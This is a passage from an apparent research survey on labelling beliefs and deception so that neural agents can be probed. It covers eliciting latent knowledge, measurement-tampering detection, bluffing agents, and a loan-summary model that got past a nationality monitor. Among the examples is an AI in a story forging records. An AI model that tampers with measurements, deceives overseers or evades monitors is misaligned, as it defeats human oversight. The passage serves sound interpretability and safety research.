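Suppose the cover lifts and the robot, which last saw the cube in the left drawer, gets a blurred image of it in the right drawer. Such images show the correct drawer 80% of the time. With a prior of 0.05 for "right", the weight for "right" is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and the weight for "left" is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, so the posterior for "right" is 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%. If the cube did move, the state label is "right", but the robot should still think the cube is probably on the left.

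Computing this label requires T and O, which are available in a simulator but not in the real world. The frequencies should come from the agent's training rather than from the test trials. If the experimenter moves the cube in half of the test trials, a posterior based on that frequency would describe a robot that had been told in advance how often the cube would be moved.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, compared such posteriors with the insides of trained agents. Their agents were recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next, and they learned to estimate Q-values. There is a mathematical reason to expect a posterior in such a network. The best achievable Q-values depend on the agent's past only through the posterior, and the posterior b and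 the hidden state h change in the same form at each step:

b_t = f(b_{t−1}; a_{t−1}, o_t)

h_t = u(h_{t−1}; a_{t−1}, o_t)

A network could therefore perform its task perfectly if its update u imitated the Bayesian update f. To see how close the networks came, Lambrechts and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the hidden state h and the posterior b, which is the number of bits by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about b. This measure counts information in any form, including forms that a linear probe would miss.

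In the T-Maze task, the agent walks down a corridor to a junction where a treasure lies either up or down. Its first observation shows which way the treasure lies, and it has to remember this until it reaches the junction. A harder version sends the agent in a random direction 30% of the time, so it can no longer be sure where it is. In another task, the agent has to climb a mountain with only a noisy reading of its altitude. A variant also hides which way the agent is facing. The exact posterior is too hard to compute in the mountain task, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a large sample of possible positions.

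In all of these tasks, the networks' information about the posterior rose during training, and networks with more of it tended to earn more reward (correlations of 0.53 to 0.82). In a corridor of length 50 without random moves, this information can't exceed log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits, because a successful agent visits 102 states equally often. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with fewer than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

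However, the correlation of 0.82 comes from this same corridor, where the agent can always work out exactly where it is. Its posterior puts all the probability on the true state, so state labels would give the same result. The tasks with real uncertainty are better evidence about beliefs, and their correlations were between 0.55 and 0.60. Reward and information both increase during training, so they would correlate somewhat even if the agent didn't use the information.

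Lambrechts and colleagues also added quantities that drifted at random and did not affect the reward. The agent received noisy observations of them, so a posterior existed for each. During training, the hidden states lost information about these quantities while gaining information about the useful ones. Researchers can therefore compute a valid belief label for a quantity even when the agent no longer keeps a belief about it. If a probe fails to predict that label, the failure may correctly indicate that the agent has no such belief.

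The posterior is also what a perfect reasoner would believe, so it suits agents that are wrong because the evidence misled them, but not agents that draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. In the drawer example, a robot that ignores blurred images stays at 5%, so a label of 17% would be wrong for it. The posterior would also be the wrong label for the blackjack agent that learned from too few hands and overestimated its chance of going over 21. If a probe's output differs from the posterior, the probe may be inaccurate or the agent may be reasoning badly, and researchers have to use the agent's choices to tell which.

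Later work has tried to bring networks closer to the posterior. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) studies agents trained on families of related tasks to use memory to adapt to each new task. These agents also had to predict their next observation, and the paper compares their behaviour and internal representations with the Bayes-optimal solution. As the title indicates, the added prediction task improved the match.

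*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) builds the belief into the network. The agent's decisions depend on a pair (μ_t, Σ_t), where μ_t is meant to estimate the state and Σ_t the uncertainty of that estimate. Researchers therefore know where to look for the belief, but training may not make Σ_t represent uncertainty, so they would still need posterior labels to check.

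### The diamond in the vault

With a simulator, the person who writes the labels knows everything the agent could know. The opposite problem arises when the agent has worked out something that its observers haven't. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described this problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

ARC's main example is a vault that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. A world model, the predictor, takes the camera images so far and a plan for the machines, and predicts the images that will follow. A search program then looks for plans whose predicted images still show the diamond. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe. Others place a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the diamond itself may be gone. To predict the images correctly, the predictor may have to represent in its activations that a screen is going up, which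 nobody can see in the images. ARC asks how to train a model to "report its latent knowledge of off-screen events".

ARC imagines a second network, the reporter, that takes the predictor's activations and answers questions about the vault. A probe for "the diamond is in the vault" is a very small reporter that answers only one question. People label the training examples, which are situations they understand. Two different readouts fit these labels. The direct translator reports what the predictor's own model implies about the diamond. The human simulator infers the predicted images from the activations and reports what a person would conclude from them.

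| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, honest images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond visibly stolen | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, convincing fake images | No | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

More labels of the same kind can't separate the two readouts, because both fit every example from the first two rows equally well. Examples from the third row push training towards the human simulator. If 20 convincing fakes slip into a set of 10,000 labelled cases, the human simulator matches every label, while the direct translator is marked wrong on those 20. More careful labellers would be fooled less often, but a simulator of a more careful person would fit their labels just as well.

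Experimenters could add cases that separate the two, as with check and the lost queen in the chess example. For instance, they could stage a theft behind a screen and label it truthfully. This would rule out a readout that imitates a naive viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who knows about screens and can still be fooled by something subtler.

Which readout training would find depends partly on which is simpler. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains the worry that a search for any mapping from the predictor's model to a human's would end with the human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, but that model stays the same size however large the predictor grows, while a direct translator may have to become more complicated as the predictor does. A linear probe is far too small to simulate a person, but it could still learn to read whether the images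 will show a diamond instead of whether the diamond is there. That would fit the labels too, and it is probably easy to read from the predictor's activations because the predictor has to produce the images.

### Proposals and counterexamples

In early 2022, ARC received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32 of them. ARC's *ELK prize results* groups proposals into families and describes counterexamples. One idea starts from two worlds with identical camera images, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so ARC considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's activations. But a reporter could use the activations as a source of random numbers to pick a world that fits the images, so its answers would vary without being true.

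Trainers could also penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers when the predictor's activations barely change. Suppose a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator reports the diamond missing nine times and then suddenly reports it safe. ARC replies that the predictor may not represent the world continuously. If it stores facts as something like sentences, inserting a "not" could barely change the activations but describe a very different world, so the penalty would fall on the direct translator.

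Several entrants proposed penalising reporters for using many of the predictor's activations, reasoning that the causes of an image differ from the image. In some situations, however, working out what a person will believe takes fewer activations than working out what is true. A reporter that can choose which activations to use would be dishonest in exactly those situations.

ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal once it can describe a plausible way for the proposal to fail. This approach doesn't show how often such failures would happen in networks people actually train.

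### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the problem into an experiment. Measurement tampering means making several measurements of an outcome look good when the outcome itself is bad. In the experiment, the vault is a list in a short computer program, and pieces of code written for a protector and a robber add, remove or alter things in it. The program then checks how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether their printed description includes a diamond. In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code has already rigged the checks for shine and description, so all three checks come out positive. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, and they call it a real positive when all three checks come out positive and the diamond is still there.

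Roger and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the results of the checks from the code. The training data were 5,000 trusted programs, in which the checks were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake positives. The researchers knew the truth about every program but used it only to score the detection methods and to train a comparison probe that shows what is achievable. The score is the ROC AUC for telling real positives from fake ones, so detecting only whether all the checks will be positive does not improve a method's score.

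The language model necessarily has a direction for "all checks positive", since it learned to predict exactly that. Probing after concept erasure removes this direction before training the probe. Let μ₊ be the mean activation of untrusted examples with all checks positive, μ₋ the mean of the other untrusted examples, and n the direction μ₊ − μ₋ scaled to length 1. Each activation z becomes

z′ = z − (z·n) n

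A probe trained on the trusted programs then has to find some other difference between positive and negative examples, ideally the diamond.

Another method uses evidence of tampering. If someone rigs one camera and forgets the other, the two disagree. Roger and colleagues therefore trained a probe to distinguish untrusted programs with conflicting checks from trusted programs, where the checks always agree. They hoped the probe would also react when tampering succeeds completely and the checks no longer conflict. A third method, the dirtiness probe, is trained to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones and relies on fake positives being stranger than real ones.

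Roger and colleagues built three more datasets in the same form. The baselines in the table are simpler ways of training on the trusted or untrusted examples.

| Dataset | A fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is gone but the code has rigged the checks | Four methods clearly beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story forges bank records after missing a profit target | The tampering-evidence probe did best but was far from perfect |
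| Text properties | A text shows the signs of a condition that it did not meet | The tampering-evidence probe beat the baselines but fell well short of the comparison probe |
| Function correctness | A faulty function passes all its tests | No method clearly improved on the baselines |

Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how good the best results were. For the diamond programs, they write in one passage that the four methods fell well short of the comparison probe, but in their summary and discussion that the methods nearly matched it. They consistently report that the methods beat the baselines there. On the stories, a probe trained only on the trusted examples scored well below 0.5, which means it ranked forgeries above real successes.

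The failure on faulty functions has at least two possible causes. The model predicted individual test results with a ROC AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the checks on the diamond, so it may not have been able to distinguish working functions from faulty ones. Conflicting test results also aren't a sign of tampering in this dataset, because a function with an honest mistake can pass some tests and fail others.

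The datasets consist of text, but the methods don't depend on it. A robot that has to put a cup in a cupboard could have a camera, a weight sensor under the shelf and a touch sensor in its gripper. Short, familiar movements would make up the trusted set, and moments when the sensors disagree would supply labels without anyone knowing where the cup is. The method can't identify who interfered with the sensors, so it would also raise the alarm if the robot had protected them from someone else's tampering. Roger and colleagues also didn't train any agent to avoid detection. An agent that loses reward whenever its sensors disagree has a reason to tamper with either all of them or none.

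### Detecting an unusual reason

The benchmark builds on a different approach to the vault. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes using cases without tampering to find the normal reason why predicted images show a diamond. A detector then tests whether this reason applies in a new case. If the images show a diamond for some other reason, a person should investigate. Nobody has to find the predictor's concept of a diamond or decide what the new reason is.

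EleutherAI, a research group, tested simple detectors of this kind on language models trained to answer as accurately as they could if the prompt began with the name Alice, and to use an unreliable rule if it began with Bob. The group's *MAD research update* reports that a simple detector separated the two kinds of behaviour with an average ROC AUC of 0.95. In its second update, the group reported much worse results on tasks other than arithmetic when it replaced Mistral 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, and called its results discouraging. The detectors worked well where the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, and these averages were closer together in Llama. Even the good results are weak evidence about tampering, because a detector could react to the name alone, whereas in the hard cases in the vault nothing visible distinguishes the fake from the real thing.

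### Whether the predictor has the concept

ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Some commentators argue that this is possible only if the human concept already exists in the predictor in some form. ARC sets no limit on how much the predictor's model may differ from a human's. If nothing in the model corresponds to the diamond, no feature of its activations distinguishes the direct translator from other readouts that fit the labels. Someone would have to supply the connection between the model and the diamond, which would require understanding the world as well as the predictor does.

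Those who think the condition holds argue that a predictor and a person are tracking the same diamond, so the predictor should benefit from the same facts, for instance that the diamond stays where it is unless something moves it. But the same object can be tracked in very different ways. A harbour office can locate a ship from its radio beacon, whose readings change smoothly, or from its timetable, which lists the next port. A method that looks for smooth changes would find the ship in the beacon readings but miss it in the timetable.

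An efficient predictor might also keep no record of the diamond once the screen is up, because the images then depend on the screen and calculating what happens behind it would be wasted computation. The predictor would have no belief about the diamond, so "stolen" would correctly label the diamond's state but not the predictor's belief. At best, someone could use the predictor's knowledge of how objects behave to calculate what the predictor had left out.

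The claim that the concept must exist may also be too strong. A predictor that tracked every atom would need no concept of a diamond, yet people who understood its code could write a rule that finds the diamond among the atoms. This only requires that the information be present and that someone know its format. Anomaly detection appears to need even less, since it only compares the reasons for predictions. Yet Roger and colleagues concede that one version of the idea relies on the predictor working out once whether the diamond is there and using the answer to predict every measurement. If the predictor instead predicts each measurement separately, there is no common reason to check. This version therefore still needs an internal counterpart to the diamond, and how often trained networks contain such counterparts to human concepts is an empirical question.

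## Labelling deception when no statement is made

An actor deceives an observer when it acts to make the observer believe something that the actor thinks is false. A label for deception therefore has to cover what the actor believes, what the observer comes to believe, and why the actor chose the action. This is easier when the actor makes a statement that can be checked. In the card game Bluff, players put cards face down and announce their rank, so the program that runs the game can compare every announcement with the cards. For this reason, *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses Bluff to study deception by language models. A poker bet or a move in a board game makes no statement that a program could check.

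### Definitions that don't need statements

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a suitable definition in 2023. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S does not believe φ. These terms are all defined by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently after observing that φ is false. The test for intention, as in the example of Bob's garage fire, is whether the agent would still have acted if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

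Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the player knows which. The player defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The player gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 point for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The opponent gets 1 point for attacking a weak player or not attacking a strong one. In equilibrium, the player always defends and the opponent attacks only if the player retreats.

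A weak player that defends meets the definition of deception. The opponent holds back, as it would if it had seen that the player was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the player was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the player is strong. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak player would retreat and score 3 points instead of 2, so it defends in order to prevent the attack.

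The player's own beliefs are less clear. It defends regardless of its type, so under the behavioural definition it has no belief about its type, even though it has observed what that type is. This meets the condition that S does not believe φ, but it does not show that S believes φ is false. Showing that requires checking what the player observed or probing its activations for its type.

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that goes through every possible setting of a game and checks each condition. They used it to keep agents from learning deceptive policies, but it could also produce labels. In their other game, S sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends T a number, and T has to guess what S saw. S usually gains when T guesses correctly, but in one game out of ten it gains more if T guesses the next number up. A deceptive S misreports only in those games, and T still does best to follow the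 signal. The signal "2" is honest when S has seen a 2 and deceptive when S has seen a 1, so a probe can't succeed by reading the signal alone. But S's input includes whether the game is one of those in which it gains from misreporting, and a probe could get every label right by reading that. The check also works only because the games are tiny, with one move per player and a fixed policy for T.

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception without referring to intention. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that differs from the signaller's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the signaller. This is easier to label because the labeller doesn't need to know what the signaller would have done otherwise. The definition would also cover a weak player in the war game that defends only because its retreat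 is blocked. These labels describe the effects of an action, so the actions they group together may have nothing in common inside the agent.

### Levels of deception in animals and networks

Smith and colleagues adapt a classification from animal research, introduced by Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson in 1986, that can be used to sort such cases. In passive deception, the misleading signal is always present, as when a stick insect looks like a twig. Conditioned deception is a response to circumstances. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, even when it doesn't need to relieve itself. In tactical deception, an animal acts to influence another's mind.

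An experimenter can distinguish passive from conditioned deception by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the signal stops. An opossum playing dead gets up when it is left alone, but a stick insect goes on looking like a twig. Distinguishing conditioned from tactical deception requires keeping the circumstances the same and changing what the observer believes. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably only learned that whining works.

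A dog that stops whining hasn't necessarily passed the test, because it may have learned that whining fails when the owner frowns. The test should therefore use a kind of evidence about the owner's beliefs that the dog has never been rewarded or punished for responding to. The same applies to a network, which may have been trained on millions of combinations of cues and outcomes.

Smith and colleagues point out that the levels of deception may have little in common internally, so a detector that works on one could fail on another. They are mainly interested in tactical deception, because a system that models its overseers may also subvert attempts to measure its behaviour. A probe trained on a dataset that puts opossums and tactical deceivers under one label could fail to detect either reliably.

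### One bluff in every three bets

Poker is a good test of these ideas because bluffing can be worked out exactly in a simplified game. The pot contains 1 unit, and player A knows whether their hand beats player B's. A can either check, after which both players show their cards, or bet 1 unit. If A bets, B can fold and give up the pot, or pay 1 unit to call and see A's cards.

Let β be the share of A's bets that are bluffs. When B calls, B wins 2 units against a bluff (the pot and A's bet) and loses 1 unit against a winning hand. B's average gain from calling is

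2β − (1 − β) = 3β − 1

B gains nothing by folding. If β is more than 1/3, B should always call, and A's bluffs lose money. If β is less than 1/3, B should always fold, and A would gain by bluffing more. β must therefore be exactly 1/3 if neither player is to gain by changing strategy. For a pot P and a bet b, the same calculation gives β = b / (P + 2b). A bluff wins 1 unit when B folds and loses 1 when B calls, so B has to call half the time.

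If half of A's hands are winners, in 100 hands A bets all 50 winners and 25 of the 50 losers. Suppose a network has learned this strategy and follows it regardless of its opponent. Whether it deceives depends on what counts as B's belief and as A's purpose.

B knows how often A bluffs, and after a bet gives A a 2/3 chance of holding a winner. This is correct over all bets, but before the bet B put that chance at only 1/2, so each bluff moves B further from the truth about that hand. On the behavioural definition, B believes that A has a winner when B folds, and doesn't believe it when B calls. Half of the bluffs therefore count as deception, and which half depends on a random choice that B makes after A has bet. No probe on A's activations could predict that choice, so labels for a probe should mark A's attempt to deceive rather than its success.

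The payoffs suggest that A bluffs to make B fold, but the network's behaviour suggests that it has no such intention. If B folded no matter what A did, A could check its losing hands and win the pot without risking a bet, yet the network would still bet half of them. Further training would change this behaviour, which suggests that the purpose belongs to the training process. A network that has learned only how often to bet deceives without intending to, as an opossum does when it plays dead. A probe applied after training would find only that the network has bad cards and is about to bet.

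Other poker agents do respond to their opponents. *Learning to Bluff* (2007) describes agents that learned to predict their opponents' reactions, and concludes that bluffing is "simply playing the odds". *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents an agent that looks for patterns in how each opponent has played and exploits them. Such an agent may still predict only whether an opponent will fold, without representing what the opponent believes. Two changes to the game would separate the possibilities:

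| | Network that has learned only a frequency | Network that predicts folds from past play | Network that tracks what the opponent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent has called every bet so far | Keeps bluffing | Stops | Stops |
| The opponent usually folds, but has seen the network's cards this time | Keeps bluffing | Keeps bluffing | Stops |

The test with exposed cards is fair only if the network can detect that its cards are exposed and has learned what that means in situations other than bluffing.

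### Written rules for bluffs

Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg trained two agents against each other in a small poker game with one private card per player and one shared card, and wrote rules to label their bluffs. One of the agents in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) was a neural network that estimates Q-values (DQN). The other used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which moves a table of probabilities towards equilibrium. The simpler rule counts any raise with an unpaired card below ten as a bluff. The other rule compares the strength s(h) of the actual hand h with what an observer would expect after seeing action a in the public context c:

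s(h) < E[ s(h′) | a, c ] and u(h, a) > u(h, passive)

To be labelled deceptive, an action must be taken with a weaker hand than it suggests, and it must be worth more on average than checking or calling. Začiragić and colleagues approximated the observer's expectation using the hands agents had held when taking the same action, and used the actual payoffs for the values u.

In 100,000 games after training, the opponent folded to 36% of CFR's bluffs and 34% of DQN's when bluffs were labelled by the simpler rule, and to 37% and 39% when they were labelled by the other. CFR bluffed more often. Začiragić and colleagues note that DQN has no built-in concept of deception and raises because raising has the highest estimated value.

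The rules are easy to apply, but they also count some honest raises as bluffs. A nine beats 28 of the other 51 cards, so a raise with a nine before the shared card appears may be an honest bet on a slightly better than average hand. Under the simpler rule, CFR's supposed bluffs were most common with sevens to nines. The other rule handles this better, but it doesn't include the agent's purpose. Raising with a weak card can be profitable because the shared card may turn it into a pair, and the rule would still count the raise as a bluff if the hand was weaker than usual.

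### Bluffs in Stratego

In richer games, human readers have had to supply the labels. Stratego is a board game in which each player commands 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. When two pieces meet, the players reveal both ranks and remove the weaker piece, except that a Spy defeats a 10 if the Spy attacks. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a network trained entirely by playing against itself. It won 42 of 50 ranked online games against strong human players.

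Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from these games. In one, DeepNash chased an 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a piece of rank 2, as if the Scout were its 10. The opponent lured the Scout next to its Spy, attacked it with the Spy, and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. In the third, DeepNash moved a Scout toward the opponent's 10 as if the Scout were a Spy, which helped DeepNash capture a 5 elsewhere a few moves later.

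Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "bluffing" because a human observer would naturally describe the moves that way. DeepNash was trained to approach an equilibrium and has no separate component that estimates what the opponent believes. Its network might still have learned to represent the opponent's beliefs, but the three games don't show that it did. Opponents' mistakes are also doubtful evidence of deception, since a player may misread a move that had an ordinary purpose.

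A rule could label at least some of these bluffs. An unrevealed Scout that chases an 8 can't carry out the threat, because it would lose the fight. A researcher could compare this with a position that has the same public history but a real 10 in the Scout's place. However, a probe trained on such pairs might only detect the piece's rank. Positions where a Scout makes the same move after the opponent has learned its rank would help rule this out, and would also show whether DeepNash still chases the 8 once the bluff is pointless.

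DeepNash's input makes this test harder to interpret. It lists the ranks that each piece, including DeepNash's own, could still have given what both players have seen. The input therefore already contains whether the opponent can still mistake the Scout for a 10. A network could respond to this entry without representing anyone's belief, so a probe for what the opponent might think needs a comparison with the raw input.

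### Agents rewarded for misleading others

If a game already contains estimates of what players believe, researchers can label deception without interpreting moves. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces a game called Rescue the General. In its main version, four blue soldiers have to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red soldier has to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier harvests trees. Soldiers can only move and shoot, and they see only a few squares around them. Only the red soldier can see which team a soldier in view belongs to.

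Aitchison and colleagues gave some red agents a bonus for actions that should make others less sure of their true role. Suppose that an observer knows what a soldier of each role z would do, and sees agent i take action a. By Bayes' rule, the observer's probability for i's true role changes by the factor

ρ = π_true(a | h) / Σ_z π_z(a | h) P(z)

Here π_z(a | h) is the probability that a soldier of role z would take action a, h is what the observer thinks agent i has seen, and P(z) is the observer's prior probability of role z. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive if the action makes the true role look less likely. The agent has no access to the observer's beliefs, so it estimates all these quantities.

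In the poker example, "holds a loser" can serve as the role. Player A bets half of its losers and three quarters of all its hands, so a bluff has ρ = 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 and a bonus of 0.41. Checking a loser has ρ = 0.5/0.25 = 2 and a bonus of −0.69. The average over A's losers is −0.14. The average can never be positive against an observer who knows the policies and the circumstances, so an agent can consistently mislead only observers who lack some of this knowledge. In Rescue the General, limited vision makes this possible.

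A separate network, the deception module, produced the estimates. During training, it learned to predict the other agents' roles, their actions, and their predictions about the agent itself. It learned the last of these from the other agents' actual predictions. Aitchison and colleagues discarded the module after training because the agents no longer needed the bonus.

Blue agents gave the true role of other players an average probability of 0.617 when red had trained with the bonus and 0.707 when it had not. Counting the players on each team would give 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues infer that red's deception left the blue agents worse off than if they had observed nothing. This is uncertain because each group had only four training runs, and the margins of error were 0.08 and 0.07. The bonus raised red's average score only from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where losing deducts 10 points.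 Red agents without the bonus didn't learn to mislead other players. The green agent increasingly misled them without any bonus, perhaps because red was imitating green and blue had become hostile to anyone who looked green.

Researchers could keep the discarded module as a source of labels. For every action, it estimates how much the actor should expect to mislead each observer. Comparing the observers' own role predictions before and after the action shows how much it actually misled them. An action that scores high on both measures is a good candidate for deception. To test its purpose, researchers could replay the moment with no observers in view. If a red soldier heads for the trees only when a blue soldier is watching, it probably does so to influence what the blue soldier believes.

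The module and the network that chooses the moves have separate weights, so the module's estimates would not show that the move-choosing network contains such estimates too. But during training, the move-choosing network also had to forecast its future bonus, so in agents with the bonus, a deception probe might do little more than recover this forecast. Agents without the bonus were never trained to make this forecast, so the green agent would be more informative to probe.

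### What researchers have probed

No published study appears to have trained a deception probe on a game-playing agent without language. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Emergent World Beliefs*. They trained a small transformer to fill in missing parts of more than two million computer-generated records of poker hands, written in a standard notation. They then probed its activations for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair. A linear probe was about 80% accurate and a small neural network about 98%.

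They also probed for equity, the chance that a hand will win given what one player can see. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with simulated values, accounting for about a third of the variation. Hand rank and equity were both easiest to read in the early layers. Hand rank can be worked out from the cards in the record, and Kamel and colleagues report no comparison with a probe on the raw input, so the probes may have computed part of the rank themselves instead of reading it from the model.

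Neither label concerns bluffing, and the network would be an odd subject for studying it because it was trained to reproduce what simulated players did and had no chips to win. Any representation of a bluff in the network would probably be a forecast about a player in the record. Still, comparing the output of an equity probe with that player's bets would identify hands played more strongly than they deserve, which is how a bluff looks from outside. A sensible first step would be to try the same probe on a poker agent that plays to win.

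### Doubts about labels for language models

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack reliable examples of strategic deception even for language models, which most work on deception probes has studied. Without such examples, nobody can check whether a detector works. They identify three ways an apparently clear case can go wrong.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model learned by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications, and another copy of the model used the summaries to decide whom to approve. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this, or it may simply have learned to use harsher words about some nationalities.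 Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely in such a narrow task, but say only further investigation could settle the question.

Many tests also ask the model to play a part, and an author who writes a lie for a character isn't trying to deceive the reader. One prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as an agent guarding documents beneath the White House, who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its ramrod posture and steady voice, as in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

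Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. If the model has in some sense accepted the new identity, "I am Qwen" is an error, and it would be wrong to label it a lie because the model gives a different answer elsewhere.

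Smith and colleagues consider several remedies and find none sufficient. A model's written reasoning can make its intention plain, but if labels depend on that reasoning, any deception the model doesn't write down is labelled honest. A probe could then do well by detecting deceptive language in the reasoning. Researchers can fine-tune a model to hold a false belief, but they must still check that it holds that belief. Labelling known falsehoods instead of deception avoids having to determine the model's purpose, but doesn't solve the problems of reflexes, role-play and changing beliefs.

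Smith and colleagues trace the difficulty of labelling deception to the way belief, desire and action are related. Observers can usually guess what an animal wants, then work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both the desire and the belief are in doubt. The most convincing sign of deceit is an action that contradicts what someone has said, but a model that only converses takes no actions besides saying things. Smith and colleagues expect agents that act in complex environments to provide better examples, and they don't think the problem is hopeless.

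### Whether game agents are easier

Game agents seem to avoid much of this. Their developers know the reward exactly. Nobody can prompt a poker network to imagine that it is someone else, and it receives its cards as input, so nobody can persuade it that it holds different ones. A simulator can also replay the same hand with only the opponent's knowledge changed. With a language model, the same experiment requires a new prompt, which might change the model's own beliefs too.

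Despite these advantages, knowing the reward is less useful than it seems, because an agent's goal may differ from its reward. A network rewarded for winning chips might have learned the goal of making opponents fold, since that usually wins chips. Its bluffs would then have a different purpose from the one its developers assume, and it might even bet a winning hand so heavily that nobody calls.

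Actions and signals are also not completely separate. In the number game of Sahbane and colleagues, S's signal has an effect only through T's belief. But a poker bet puts money at risk as well as sending a signal, and a chase in Stratego can drive a piece away even if the opponent recognises the bluff. Game agents also have the reverse of the language model's problem, because they act but make no assertions for their actions to contradict. The nearest substitute is to compare what an agent does when others can see it with what it does when they can't.

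The greatest drawback is that an agent simple enough to label easily may be capable only of conditioned deception. Self-play in one game gives a network millions of chances to learn which misleading moves work in which positions, so it may never need a general idea of what its opponent believes. A bluff can therefore be correctly labelled as deception and still be at the level that matters least to Smith and colleagues.

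Even correct labels may not be enough for a probe to work on stronger agents that search during play. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which combines a trained network with this kind of search and beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another, without any internal feature for them, because its search finds each one separately. Bluffs could arise from search in the same way, leaving no feature in the network for a probe to find.

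### From bluffs to other deception

If a probe detects bluffs in one game, researchers can partly test whether it has found something more general within the same network. In Stratego, a player can bluff by making a weak piece look strong, such as a Scout posing as a 10, or a strong piece look weak, such as a 10 posing as a minor piece. A probe trained only on bluffs with weak pieces might learn to detect weak pieces instead of bluffs, and would then rank bluffs with strong pieces below honest moves. DeepNash also conceals information by avoiding some moves. In one position it did not capture a 6 with its 9, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. A probe for deceptive moves could easily miss this kind of concealment, since the revealing move is never made.

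Research on language models gives reason to expect such failures. The benchmark *AgentDecept* defines separate probe targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation instead of using one direction for all deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study of four models in which further reinforcement learning lowered the average ROC AUC of probes tested outside their own domain to 0.376, although the training had not targeted the probes.

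*The Truth Was Never Gone* tests whether the information is still there after such a failure. It uses a controlled game that separates the true value of a bit, the answer the model is supposed to give, and the symbol it writes. Probes trained only on examples where the model complied scored near zero on deceptive examples, meaning they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive examples scored 1.000. A bluff probe could presumably be repaired similarly, by adding strong pieces posing as weak ones to its training data. This requires labels for every kind of deception the probe should cover, and researchers lack those labels for tactical deception.

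Only the procedure for making labels carries over from a poker network to a robot controller, because a direction found in one can't be applied to the other. The procedure needs an opponent whose knowledge the experimenter can change. When a robot hides a fault from its operator, the experimenter may not be able to change what the operator knows, unless they can also simulate the operator's view.

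## Labels borrowed from instructions and language models

Comments on Go games made poor labels partly because reviewers left out obvious patterns. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and outputs a text answer, avoids this problem because researchers can query it about every frame, and the agent itself doesn't have to process any language. Some robots receive instructions, which researchers have also used as labels. Researchers have also translated the messages that agents learn to send each other into human phrases.

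### Annotating game frames

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, trained game-playing agents that have to act through named concepts. The first part of the network, g, turns the image s into concepts such as the position of a key. The second part, f, chooses an action from these concepts alone:

π(s) = f(g(s))

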